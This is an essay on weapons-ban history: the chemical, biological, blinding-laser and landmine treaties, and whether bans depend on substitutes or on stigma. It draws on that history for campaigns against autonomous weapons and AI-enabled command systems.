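# Do weapons bans succeed only when great powers hold substitutes? The historical record and its implications for military AI

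## The four bans and the military uses of AI in question

A weapons ban forbids a whole class of weapon, or one defined use of it. It differs from a limit on numbers, such as a ceiling on battleships, which lets every side keep some. Since 1925 states have agreed bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons, lasers designed to blind and anti-personnel mines. People who want to restrain military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these bans as precedents, but how far they apply to AI depends on why states accepted them.

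A common explanation is that bans succeed only when the great powers hold substitutes for the banned weapon. A great power here is a state whose refusal alone could deprive a ban of most of its military effect, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. A substitute is another weapon or method that achieves the same military objective and whose expense and drawbacks the state will accept. The rival explanation is that stigma, law and campaigning can make states give up weapons they would otherwise want.

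The disagreement matters to campaigners because they have to choose which military uses of AI to oppose. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, but that states might still prohibit or regulate particular uses. If states will only ban what they can replace, a campaign against a use of AI that has no substitute will probably fail with the governments that matter most, and campaigners would achieve more by opposing uses that armies could manage without. If stigma can outweigh military value, they can oppose whichever use they think most dangerous, even if armies value it highly. Scharre and Lamberth take a position between these two. They rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control,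 and they observe that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to conclude that no militarily valuable weapon can ever be banned.

### What the treaties forbid

Some rules forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile a weapon, while others forbid only its use in war. The four bans rest on five treaties, which differ a good deal in this respect.

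| Treaty | What it forbids | Inspections | Members | United States, China, Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war; not production or possession | None | 147 | All three belong |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, production, possession and transfer; no separate clause on use | None | 189 | All three belong |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, production, possession and use | Yes, routine and surprise | 193 | All three belong |
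| CCW protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer; not development or possession | None | 111 | All three belong |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Use, production, possession and transfer | No routine inspections; members report on themselves | 162 | None belongs |

Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes the protocol as a contract whose members agree to be bound "as between themselves". A state that suffers a gas attack may therefore answer with gas, and the protocol does not protect states, colonies or insurgent groups outside it. Many governments spelled out this right to retaliate in reservations when they joined. Most have since withdrawn them, because the two later conventions on chemical and biological weapons apply whatever the other side does. Zanders counts 146 members on 1 April 2025. Verdragenbank's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating,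 Poisonous...*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Honduras as joining that June, Russia (then the Soviet Union) in 1928, China in 1929 and the United States in 1975. Most governments and legal scholars now think the ban binds even states that never joined.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Legality depends on purpose, so a culture of anthrax may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. The treaty has no inspectors to check. Members have agreed instead to submit yearly declarations about their high-security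 laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. A member that suspects another of cheating can also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto there. The convention leaves the explicit ban on use to the Geneva Protocol, though in practice a ban on possession largely rules out use as well.

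UNODA puts the membership at 189 in April 2026. Its *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* includes all three great powers among the parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

Only the Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their chemical activities to it. Its teams visit production sites, sometimes without warning, and oversee the destruction of existing stocks, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Weapons* explains. OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) recorded 193 member states. Wikipedia's article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* still gave that figure in March 2026, when only Egypt, Israel,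 North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

The ban on blinding lasers is much narrower. It is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that provides a framework for separate agreements on particular weapons and also hosts the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not ban developing or storing them, and it has no inspections or penalties, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has pointed out. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs. They may also aim lasers at an enemy's optical equipment, even if this incidentally blinds the person behind it, though they must take all feasible precautions against doing so. The text, reproduced in the Legal Tools database, defines blindness as irreversible loss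 that leaves vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart, measured with both eyes. The United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the official record of who has joined, lists 111 parties, including China since 1998, Russia since 1999 and the United States since 2009.

The Mine Ban Treaty outlaws the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and obliges members to destroy the mines they have and to help victims (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times*, 2026). It applies to mines that the victim sets off. When Australia joined, it declared its understanding that the definition excludes munitions that a soldier detonates by command (reproduced in Verdragenbank, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). On this reading,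 the treaty can ban one charge and allow another that does the same damage, depending on whether a person decides when it explodes.

The Ottawa Treaty binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report from late November. That figure accounts for five European withdrawals and the additions of Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not joined, according to Wikipedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

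Size of membership is a poor guide to great-power support. The laser protocol has the fewest members of the five treaties but includes all three great powers, while the Mine Ban Treaty has 51 more members and includes none of them. Inspections don't explain great-power support either, since the great powers joined three treaties that have none. These figures measure only adoption, meaning who joins. Compliance (who obeys in war) and effect (how much the ban changes states' behavior) need other evidence, and a treaty can do well on one measure and badly on another.

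### The two rules behind the campaigns

Campaigns for these bans have drawn on two older, more general rules of the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross included both in its 2005 study of customary law, which binds states through settled practice whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Both rules cover civil wars as well as wars between states, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

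One rule protects soldiers by prohibiting means of warfare that by their nature cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The law lets an army wound and kill enemy combatants, but it forbids a weapon that adds injury without adding military gain. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves splinters of glass in the body. The glass does nothing extra to take the soldier out of the fight, but surgeons struggle to remove it because it does not show on X-rays. When Sweden joined the laser protocol, it said in a declaration recorded by the United Nations that permanently blinding soldiers with lasers violates the same rule. Whether suffering is unnecessary depends on the military gain and, in practice, on how much suffering another weapon would have inflicted for the same gain. A legal argument about a weapon's cruelty can therefore turn fairly quickly into an argument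 about which other weapons could serve the same purpose.

The rule against indiscriminate weapons protects civilians by prohibiting weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that a user cannot aim them at a military target or cannot contain their effects. A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowd commits an unlawful attack, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon because soldiers can aim it at military targets. An infectious disease is indiscriminate by nature because nobody can control how far it spreads. With mines, the problem also extends over time, since a mine laid against infantry may still be live after the infantry has left and farmers have returned. ABC News reports that civilians made up about 84 per cent of the 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance that campaigners recorded for 2025.

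The law already prohibits cruel and indiscriminate weapons, but its general rules name hardly any. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to check whether each new weapon would break the law, but the government that wants the weapon does the checking. A separate ban removes that judgement from the government for one named class of weapon. It also helps each army predict what the others will do. Scharre and Lamberth think this clarity is essential, because simple rules such as "no gas" have held better than qualified ones.

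The rule on unnecessary suffering is of little use to campaigners against AI weapons, because a missile wounds in the same way whether a person or a program picked its target. The rule on indiscriminate weapons is more useful to them, but its force depends on how reliably a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which varies with the software and the setting and may improve. This probably helps explain why so much of the argument about AI weapons concerns human control, which neither rule mentions.

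### Autonomous weapons and AI-enabled command systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose an army launches an armed drone to patrol a stretch of road for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. The drone's software compares its camera images with stored images of tanks. When the software finds a match, the drone dives and explodes. A person chose the road, the two hours and the category "tank", but nobody chose this particular target or checked whether it was in fact a tank, or whether a family was sheltering beside it. This is autonomous targeting, in which software selects and attacks a target without a person choosing it. If the same drone sent its picture back and waited for an operator to approve the strike, the targeting would no longer be autonomous, though the drone might still fly itself.

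Definitions of autonomous weapons differ mainly in how they treat the human role. Natalie Nunn, a lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), focuses on systems that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" lets a rule cover a weapon whose operator has a button to press but no real chance to judge, though governments can disagree about what it requires. Nunn proposes banning such systems if they attack people and strictly regulating the rest. An old-fashioned mine has no software and does not move, but on a loose reading it is also a kind of autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without any further decision by the soldier who laid it.

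An AI-enabled command system is software that finds and ranks targets, recommends actions or passes orders while a person formally decides. For example, a program at a headquarters might combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio signals. It then lists forty probable artillery positions in order of importance and suggests which battery should fire at each. An officer reads the list and approves the strikes, and human crews fire the guns.

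The difference lies in who makes the last choice before an attack. Software makes it for the drone on the road, while the officer in the headquarters makes it, at least formally, for the command system. An officer who spends twenty minutes on each position, with access to the original images, is making a decision in the ordinary sense. An officer who approves all forty in five minutes has about seven seconds for each and may be doing little more than approving the software's choices. The system still counts as a command system because a person formally decides, but its results may be close to those of an autonomous weapon.

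The two also differ in what a treaty could control. An autonomous weapon is a physical object with a warhead, which a state can in principle declare, store or destroy. A command system is mostly code and procedure, and parts of it may also do harmless work, such as planning supply routes. Scrapping it would leave the state's stock of weapons unchanged. Nunn makes the related point that soldiers can map and clear a minefield, but that algorithmic targeting spreads through software, doctrine and procurement and is likely to be much harder to remove once armies depend on it.

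## The substitution explanation and what would refute it

The claim that states give up only the weapons they can spare is about a century old, though its early form concerned useless weapons rather than replaceable ones. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, examined the records of the 1899 and 1907 Hague peace conferences to see which weapons the delegates had restricted. They had let armies and navies keep high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes, but had condemned expanding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and the dropping of explosives from free balloons, which he called "perfectly useless". He concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

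His best example is the explosive bullet. Governments renounced it at St Petersburg in 1868, before any army had fired one in war. Such bullets proved useful in air combat during the First World War, and in 1923 an international commission of jurists drafted rules for air warfare that permitted them. No government had ratified those rules by 1928, so states had not formally repealed the ban, although the jurists had been willing to relax it for a useful weapon.

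A weapon can be very effective without its owner needing it, and Royse partly recognized this. He writes in his foreword that no power in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon "to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon". A power with an equally good alternative could give up an effective weapon without disadvantage.

Watts's *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) comes closer to the idea of a substitute. He lists six criteria for telling which weapons states will agree to regulate, and thinks effectiveness may be the most important. By effectiveness he means the power to win a war outright, or to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot reach. His example of reach is incendiary weapons, such as flamethrowers, which drive burning fuel deep into a bunker. Watts thinks few other weapons are as effective against people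 inside. Gas can also reach them, but it acts slowly, costs more and may drift back over the soldiers who released it. Campaigners have fought hard against incendiaries, whose victims suffer terribly, yet states have restricted them only near concentrations of civilians.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, clearly distinguishes replaceable weapons from ineffective ones. She compares successful and failed bans, identifies eight traits that seem to help a ban, and uses them to argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would probably fail. One trait is that the weapon is ineffective. Another is that "other means exist for accomplishing a similar military objective". For example, a laser that permanently blinds soldiers would put them out of action efficiently, but so would one that dazzles them temporarily. She finds that most failed bans targeted weapons that were both extremely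 effective and, at the time, unique. But she does not think that law always gives way to effective weapons. She counts gas as an exception and landmines as a possible one, so her work does not support the claim that bans succeed only when great powers hold substitutes.

Devereaux (2020) does hold something close to the strict view. In the blog essay *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, he judges a weapon by what it adds over its replacement, and argues that high explosive does the job better than gas for a well-equipped army. He infers that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway". "Useless" is the wrong word, because he says himself that gas does something, and his argument is that a modern army has something better.

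### What a weapon adds to an arsenal

The quantity that matters here is marginal military value, v:

v = V(arsenal with the weapon) − V(arsenal without it)

V stands for how well the state can expect to do in the wars it is preparing for. Suppose an army expects to face a hundred tanks, and its missiles and artillery would stop 80 of them. A new rocket would raise that to 83, so the rocket's marginal value is three tanks, even if it could stop 50 as the army's only weapon. A poorer army whose old guns stop 20 tanks might stop 60 with the same rocket, which makes the rocket's marginal value 40 tanks. Devereaux likewise expects weak armies to value gas more than strong ones do, because their alternatives are worse.

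The rich army can give up the rocket because it has a substitute. A state may also be willing to give up a weapon, or refrain from using it, for reasons unrelated to substitutes, and people who argue about bans often fail to distinguish these reasons.

The weapon may not work. The free balloon of 1899 drifted with the wind, so it would have been a poor bomber even for an army with no alternative.

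The enemy may have a cheap defence. Gas, for example, does much less harm to soldiers with masks and protective suits. In that case v is low because of what the enemy owns, so the weapon may still be valuable against rebels or civilians without protection. It may also become valuable again if someone finds a way through the defence.

A state may also hold back from using a weapon because its enemy could retaliate with the same one. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of Hitler, who at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would bomb German ones. Britain did so after German bombers hit central London by mistake. Bombers were useful to Germany and hard to replace. This kind of deterrence also gives a state a reason to keep the weapon, since its own stock deters the other side.

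A state may refrain from using a weapon because it has a substitute or because it fears retaliation. In the first case, it will want the weapon back if the substitute runs short or an enemy learns to counter it. In the second, it may still use the weapon against an enemy that cannot retaliate. Only the first case is evidence that substitutes make bans possible, but an observer who sees only that an army isn't using a weapon can't tell which case it is.

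### When a great power prefers a ban

Suppose a great power has to choose between a ban and a world in which everyone may keep the weapon. Three more quantities matter besides v:

- d is the harm the state would avoid if its rivals gave the weapon up.
- p is the chance that a ban makes them do so.
- s is stigma, the political, legal and moral cost the state expects to pay for holding or using the weapon.

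Without a ban, the state has the benefit of the weapon, pays the stigma and suffers the harm from its rivals, which comes to v − s − d. With a ban it loses the benefit and escapes the stigma, but still suffers the harm if the rivals cheat, which comes to −(1 − p) × d. Subtracting one from the other, the state prefers the ban when

p × d + s > v

Suppose, as an invented example, that v is 10, d is 6, p is 0.5 and s is 2. The left side is 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5, which is less than 10, so the state refuses the ban. If it acquires a substitute that cuts v to 3, it accepts, because 5 is more than 3. Without a substitute, it also accepts if campaigners raise the stigma, s, from 2 to 8, or if greater fear of the rivals' weapons raises d from 6 to 18. Either change alone brings the left side to 11, which is more than 10. Perfect inspections could raise p to 1, but the left side would then be only 8, so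 the state would still refuse.

The inequality holds if v is low, but also if s or d is high, so it does not by itself make substitutes necessary. The claim that bans succeed *only* when great powers hold substitutes is therefore empirical. It requires that stigma and the fear of rivals' weapons have never been enough on their own to outweigh the value of a weapon that a great power needed.

The criteria in the literature fit these four terms fairly well, though some of them could go in more than one row.

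| Term | Crootof | Watts | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, marginal military value | Ineffective weapon; other means exist; narrow ban | Effectiveness; wide deployment; novelty, which leaves v uncertain | Military value |
| d, harm from rivals' weapons | No separate trait | Disruptiveness, meaning a threat to whoever now dominates | Wish to restrain adversaries; risk of instability |
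| p, chance that rivals comply | Clear ban; commitment of enough states | No separate criterion | Clear rule; ability to comply; ability to verify; few states needed |
| s, stigma | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects; public concern; earlier rules | Notoriety; wounds that field hospitals cannot treat | Horribleness; earlier rules |

Scharre and Lamberth come closest to the inequality. They divide the problem into desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", and feasibility, which covers whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it and check on one another. They also stress reciprocity, arguing that armies at war hold back mainly because they fear enemy retaliation and that international disapproval has little effect. If that is right, p × d may often matter more than s.

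The term d can explain who asks for a ban. When the jurists met in 1923, the Dutch, Japanese and Italian delegations wanted tighter limits on bombing than the other delegations. Royse could only guess at their motives, but he pointed out that Dutch and Japanese cities were badly exposed to air attack and that Italians remembered the raids of the First World War.

The inequality simplifies by treating a state as a single actor, when an air force may value a weapon that the foreign ministry would happily trade away. It also compares stigma with tank losses, which nobody can measure in the same units. But anyone who uses it to explain a ban has to say which of the four quantities changed.

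It also shows a complication for the substitution explanation, which is that rivals may hold the same substitute. If they do, a ban spares the state little harm, because rivals will use the substitute against it instead. In the example, a shared substitute might cut v to 3 and d from 6 to 1. The left side would then be 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, which is less than 3, and the state would refuse the ban after all. If the substitute is so good that v and d both fall to nearly nothing, the inequality reduces to s > 0. Even slight stigma would then be enough for a ban, but the ban would change very little on the battlefield.

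### Adoption, compliance and effect

Whether such a ban counts as a success depends on the measure. It may do well on adoption and compliance, since states give up little by joining and obeying, and still have almost no effect, because they would have behaved in much the same way without it.

Crootof calls a ban successful if states enact it and it limits use of the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth look for restrained behaviour, even if it is partial, is temporary or arises without a treaty. Both definitions require more than signatures, but neither makes it easy to separate restraint that a ban caused from restraint that would have happened anyway.

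Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school district cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent. A school board member attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the wrong notes, and finds about the same small number in both. She decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose treaties that were easy to keep.

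They call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it, and shallow if it does not. Many of the American arms agreements they reviewed were shallow, at least until the end of the Cold War. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at roughly the number that each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, was the most ambitious arms control agreement they knew of, and it also had the most trouble with compliance. These treaties limited numbers rather than banning weapons, but the same reasoning applies to bans. A ban may have changed a good deal even if some members cheated, whereas states can comply perfectly with one that has no effect.

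Depth also affects how much enforcement a treaty needs. In their model of two countries that are each tempted to cheat on a tariff agreement, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. The deepest cut the model can sustain, about 37 per cent, requires the threat of retaliation that never ends. Three weapons bans that the great powers belong to have no inspections, possibly because the governments involved expected little temptation to cheat. That would fit the substitution explanation well, but it would also make those bans weak evidence of what a ban can do to a weapon that armies badly want.

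Still, a ban that was shallow when governments signed it may deepen later. Crootof notes that a ban can create some of the stigma that later sustains it. Military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as unlawful because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them. If a new invention made such a weapon valuable again and great powers still refused to build it, the ban would have become deep. Devereaux, by contrast, thinks armies would quickly return to gas if someone developed an agent that protective suits could not stop.

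### Three versions of the claim

People who say that bans depend on substitutes mean different things. The strict version is that a ban can succeed only if a substitute exists. Taken literally, this version would be refuted by a ban on a useless weapon, since nobody needs a substitute for one. A fairer reading is that great powers never give up a weapon with a high marginal military value, and one clear counterexample would refute that.

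A weaker version treats substitutes as one of several influences that make a ban more likely. Crootof holds roughly this view, as do Scharre and Lamberth. Watts does too, since he thinks patient campaigning can make states accept limits on effective, widely used weapons, and he allows that politics, culture or religion may matter more than anything about the weapon itself. Because this version claims only a tendency, no single case can refute it. Testing it would require comparing many attempted bans, including the failures, to see whether bans did better when substitutes were available.

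In the most cynical version of the explanation, strong states ban the weapons of weak ones, and the great power's substitute matters because its rival has none. The great power gives up little, since v is low for it, and gains a lot, since the weapon was mainly a threat to it. The weaker state's position is the reverse.

Royse has a good example from 1856, when the European powers met in Paris and abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels. Britain and France called it barbarous. The United States had a small navy and counted on privateers to make up the difference in a war, and President Pierce objected that abolition would increase "the aggressive capacity of great naval powers". The Americans offered to give up privateers if navies also stopped seizing private property at sea, which would have reduced the harm that stronger navies could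 do to them.

The American naval captain J. O. Fisher tells an older story in his introduction to Royse's book. In 1804 the British prime minister, William Pitt, hired the inventor Robert Fulton to develop submarine warfare, and the next year Fulton blew up a brig in front of him. Earl St Vincent, an admiral, thought Pitt was a fool to back a kind of warfare that Britain did not need, since it already commanded the seas, and that could end that command. Britain destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in the same month as Fulton's demonstration, and the government then lost interest in him. By the 1920s, after submarines had nearly ended its command of the sea, Britain wanted to outlaw them.

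It failed, and Watts thinks this is typical. The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow, which he reads as an attempt to protect mounted nobles, also failed, as did early efforts to ban firearms. He finds few if any cases in which a dominant power suppressed a weapon that threatened its dominance. Strong states may well want to ban such weapons, but their weaker opponents have every reason to refuse, because a new weapon that works against a great power is by definition useful.

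Some statistical evidence supports the idea that weaker states see arms control this way. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, Tobias Risse found that lesser powers support arms control less when they have a rivalry with a major power. He explains this by arguing that major powers steer negotiations to spare their own weapons and restrict those of their rivals. Rivalry with another major power did not substantially affect major powers' own support. These results concern attitudes to arms control in general, so they cannot show whether substitutes explain the pattern.

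### Circular reasoning and how to avoid it

An analyst can easily defend the strict version in a way that makes it impossible to refute, and therefore worthless. When a great power accepts a ban, the analyst looks for another weapon in its arsenal that does a similar job and counts the case as confirmation. The analyst can always find one by describing the job broadly enough. A rifle is a substitute for poison gas if the job is to kill soldiers, and for nearly any weapon if the job is to win the war.

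The literature has this problem to some degree. When Royse says that no power has *voluntarily* curbed an effective weapon to its disadvantage, one can answer any counter-example by saying that the power would not have agreed unless it saw some advantage. Crootof's eighth trait is sufficient commitment by states, which she calls the best indicator of success, but a successful ban consists mostly of states being committed to it. By Watts's criteria, poison is disruptive because it has long been used to assassinate rulers, so states should have resisted a ban. He answers that poison disrupts politics rather than battles. This may be true, and he is open about the difficulty, but he made the distinction only after he knew how the case had turned out.

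The remedy is to rely on evidence about substitutes that predates the decision. War plans, budgets, field trials and staff studies can show what the army wanted the weapon to do and whether it thought anything else could do that job. Later statements are much less reliable, because ministers who have just signed a treaty have a reason to say that the weapon was never much use, and generals who have lost a weapon will naturally look for another. If a government funded a replacement only after giving up the weapon, the replacement cannot explain the decision unless planners were already counting on it. The most credible evidence comes from people who speak against their own interest, such as an officer who wants to keep the weapon but admits that the army could manage without it.

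The strict version would be false if a single case met all of these conditions:

- A great power joined a ban, or gave up the weapon without joining, and kept to this when it had something to gain by breaking it.
- Records from before the decision show that its armed forces wanted the weapon for a particular task and knew of no other way to do it at a cost they would accept.
- The weapon worked against the enemies they expected to fight, whatever masks, armour or other defences those enemies had.
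- The state's behaviour changed from its earlier course, so that the ban did more than record a decision to scrap old stock.

Such a case would not by itself prove the rival explanation right. The state might have given up a valuable weapon because it feared its rivals having it and trusted them to give it up too. In that case p × d would be high, and stigma need not have played any part. To credit stigma, one would want to see the state hold back even against enemies who lacked the weapon and could not retaliate.

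The accession of smaller states to a ban proves little either way. Devereaux points out that American allies can renounce cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and still count on the United States to use them in a common war, so the American arsenal serves as their substitute. The strict version of the explanation claims only that bans need substitutes, so a great power that had a good substitute and still refused a ban would not refute it. Many such refusals would, however, count against the weaker claim that substitutes make bans more likely.

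## The normative explanation and what would refute it

Supporters of the normative explanation claim that stigma (s in the inequality p × d + s > v) can outweigh the value (v) of a weapon the state needs. They also claim that stigma can reduce v over the years, which challenges the substitution explanation more seriously.

The political scientist Richard Price did much to develop this view. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995), he asked why gas, out of countless new weapons, is singled out as morally illegitimate. He looked for the answer in historical accidents and in the power of some states over others. Scholars call a very strong rule of this kind a taboo, and people who hold one do not weigh the benefits of breaking it. Someone who objects to a weapon only because it kills many civilians holds a weaker rule, since a version that killed fewer would meet the objection.

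### How stigma restrains governments

Stigma can restrain leaders who do not share it. When President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, discussed how to end the Korean War in the spring of 1953, they wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any other weapon. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, conclude that hostile public opinion worried the two men more than any material obstacle. They saw stigma only as a disadvantage of using the weapons, which is how it enters the inequality.

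Some stigma arises by accident. After the First World War, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both exaggerated the danger of gas. Their warnings frightened the public and unintentionally strengthened the demand for a ban. Campaigners also create stigma deliberately. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* identifies a worldwide grassroots movement as one cause of the nuclear taboo, alongside Cold War power politics.

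Campaigners can also extend an older prohibition to a new weapon, a tactic Price (1998) calls grafting in *Reversing the Gun Sights*. They then only have to persuade governments that the new weapon belongs with weapons and practices those governments already reject. Opponents of mines, for example, appealed to existing weapons taboos and the rule against harming civilians, according to E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War*.

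In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet developed, largely because they thought the ban would matter little. Diplomats at Washington in 1922 and Geneva in 1925 could then present a ban on gas as the restatement of an old rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that they would have agreed to it without that precedent. The 1899 ban initially required states to give up almost nothing, as Royse would have expected, but it may have helped to produce a ban that later required them to give up something useful.

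Stigma can keep a weapon out of an army's doctrine and training long before a war. Officers who have never planned for a weapon's use or practised with it will be unready to use it when an opportunity comes. Price and Tannenwald think this helps explain why armies did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War.

Identity can restrain even a government that expects no punishment, because its officials think their kind of state does not use certain weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, a senior American official reportedly dismissed the nuclear option, saying "We just don't do things like that." For gas, the relevant identity was that of a "civilized" nation, and it gave little protection to peoples the European powers did not consider civilized. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Italians argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilized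 nation.

Campaigns shame governments by making them give reasons in public. Once officials say they share a campaign's humanitarian aims, campaigners can point to every policy that conflicts with them. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, calls this rhetorical entrapment. He uses it to explain why the Obama administration announced in 2014 that it would adopt almost all of the mine ban despite military opposition, though the United States still did not join the treaty. Such campaigns do not work everywhere. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, lists conditions they seem to need, including uncertainty about policy, a chance to recast the issue, money and well-placed partners.

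Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a norm spreads among governments. Committed individuals first persuade some states to adopt it. After a tipping point, other states follow because of international pressure, even if few of their own citizens ask for the change. In the last stage, officials take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and those adopters must include the states without which the norm would fail in its purpose. For a weapons ban, those states will often be the great powers, so signatures from many small states may not be enough.

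### Military value as a result of stigma

The best normative argument against substitution reverses the usual order of cause and effect:

1. A weapon's value depends on what an army has invested in it, including research, training, protective clothing and means of delivery.
2. Armies invest in weapons that they expect their governments to let them use.
3. Stigma lowers that expectation.
4. Stigma therefore tends to make a weapon less valuable, and the army can spend the money it saves on alternatives.

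If this is right, a weapon's low value when a state gave it up may be an effect of the norm. In a 2013 essay on Syria, Price argues that the taboo is partly why gas never became as catastrophic as people had feared.

Suppose that a crude weapon has a marginal value of 3, and that a development programme costing 2 would raise this to 10. If planners see a 90 per cent chance that the government will permit the weapon's use, they can expect the programme to add 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so they fund it. If stigma cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the expected gain is only 1.4, so they cancel the programme and the weapon's value stays at 3. In the earlier example, a substitute cut v from 10 to 3, and the state then accepted a ban. Here stigma keeps v at 3 without any substitute, so someone who measures v only when the state signs the treaty cannot tell whether stigma or a substitute made it low.

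Stigma can also lead a state to develop the substitute. The United States built its early nuclear arsenal partly because it gave more destructive power for the money than conventional forces did. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo later reversed this preference, leading the government to pay for precise conventional weapons that leaders would find politically easier to use. In their view, states would never have looked for alternatives if they had seen nuclear weapons as uncontroversial, like grenades or artillery shells. This probably overstates the role of stigma, because an air force also has military reasons to want bombs that hit their targets.

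It is also hard to say how much of an army's neglect of a weapon comes from stigma. Officers had other reasons to neglect gas. They were unsure of its value, it burdened their supply lines, and many disliked new methods. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro explains the restraint of the Second World War largely by the organisational cultures of the armed forces. Price and Tannenwald reply that new weapons often meet this kind of resistance but armies rarely abstain from them completely, so something more must have held gas back. Their reply depends on a claim about weapons in general, yet they admit that they did not study weapons that never acquired a taboo. They mention the machine gun, which neither side in the First World War renounced, though both would have been better off if they had. Their reply is plausible, but it remains unproven because they made no systematic comparison.

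Stigma against a weapon does not always leave an army unprepared to use it. Nuclear weapons have been central to American war plans since the late 1940s. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge that the nuclear taboo took hold among civilian leaders and the public, but that the armed forces as an institution did not share it.

Even if the argument succeeds, the strict version of the substitution explanation could still be correct as a prediction, since great powers might give up only weapons of low value. But campaigners would not have to wait for someone to invent a substitute. They could help to keep a weapon's value low by opposing it before armies had invested much in it.

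### How the argument can become circular

A supporter of the normative explanation can make it as impossible to refute as the circular form of its rival. If a state holds back from a useful weapon, the supporter can say that stigma restrained it or, if the weapon is useless, that stigma kept it useless. If the state uses the weapon and lies about it, the supporter can cite the lie as evidence that the norm still exists.

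Price and Tannenwald say that fear of retaliation or a lack of readiness may matter politically only because a taboo already exists, and they reject attempts to divide the credit between norms and other causes. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* adds that a violation does not necessarily invalidate a norm. Each point is reasonable, but someone who accepts all of them may struggle to name any outcome that would count against the normative explanation. In adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a reader makes a similar objection to those two scholars' account of slavery. They say that slavery depended on a belief that it was appropriate, but he thinks the main evidence for this belief is slavery itself.

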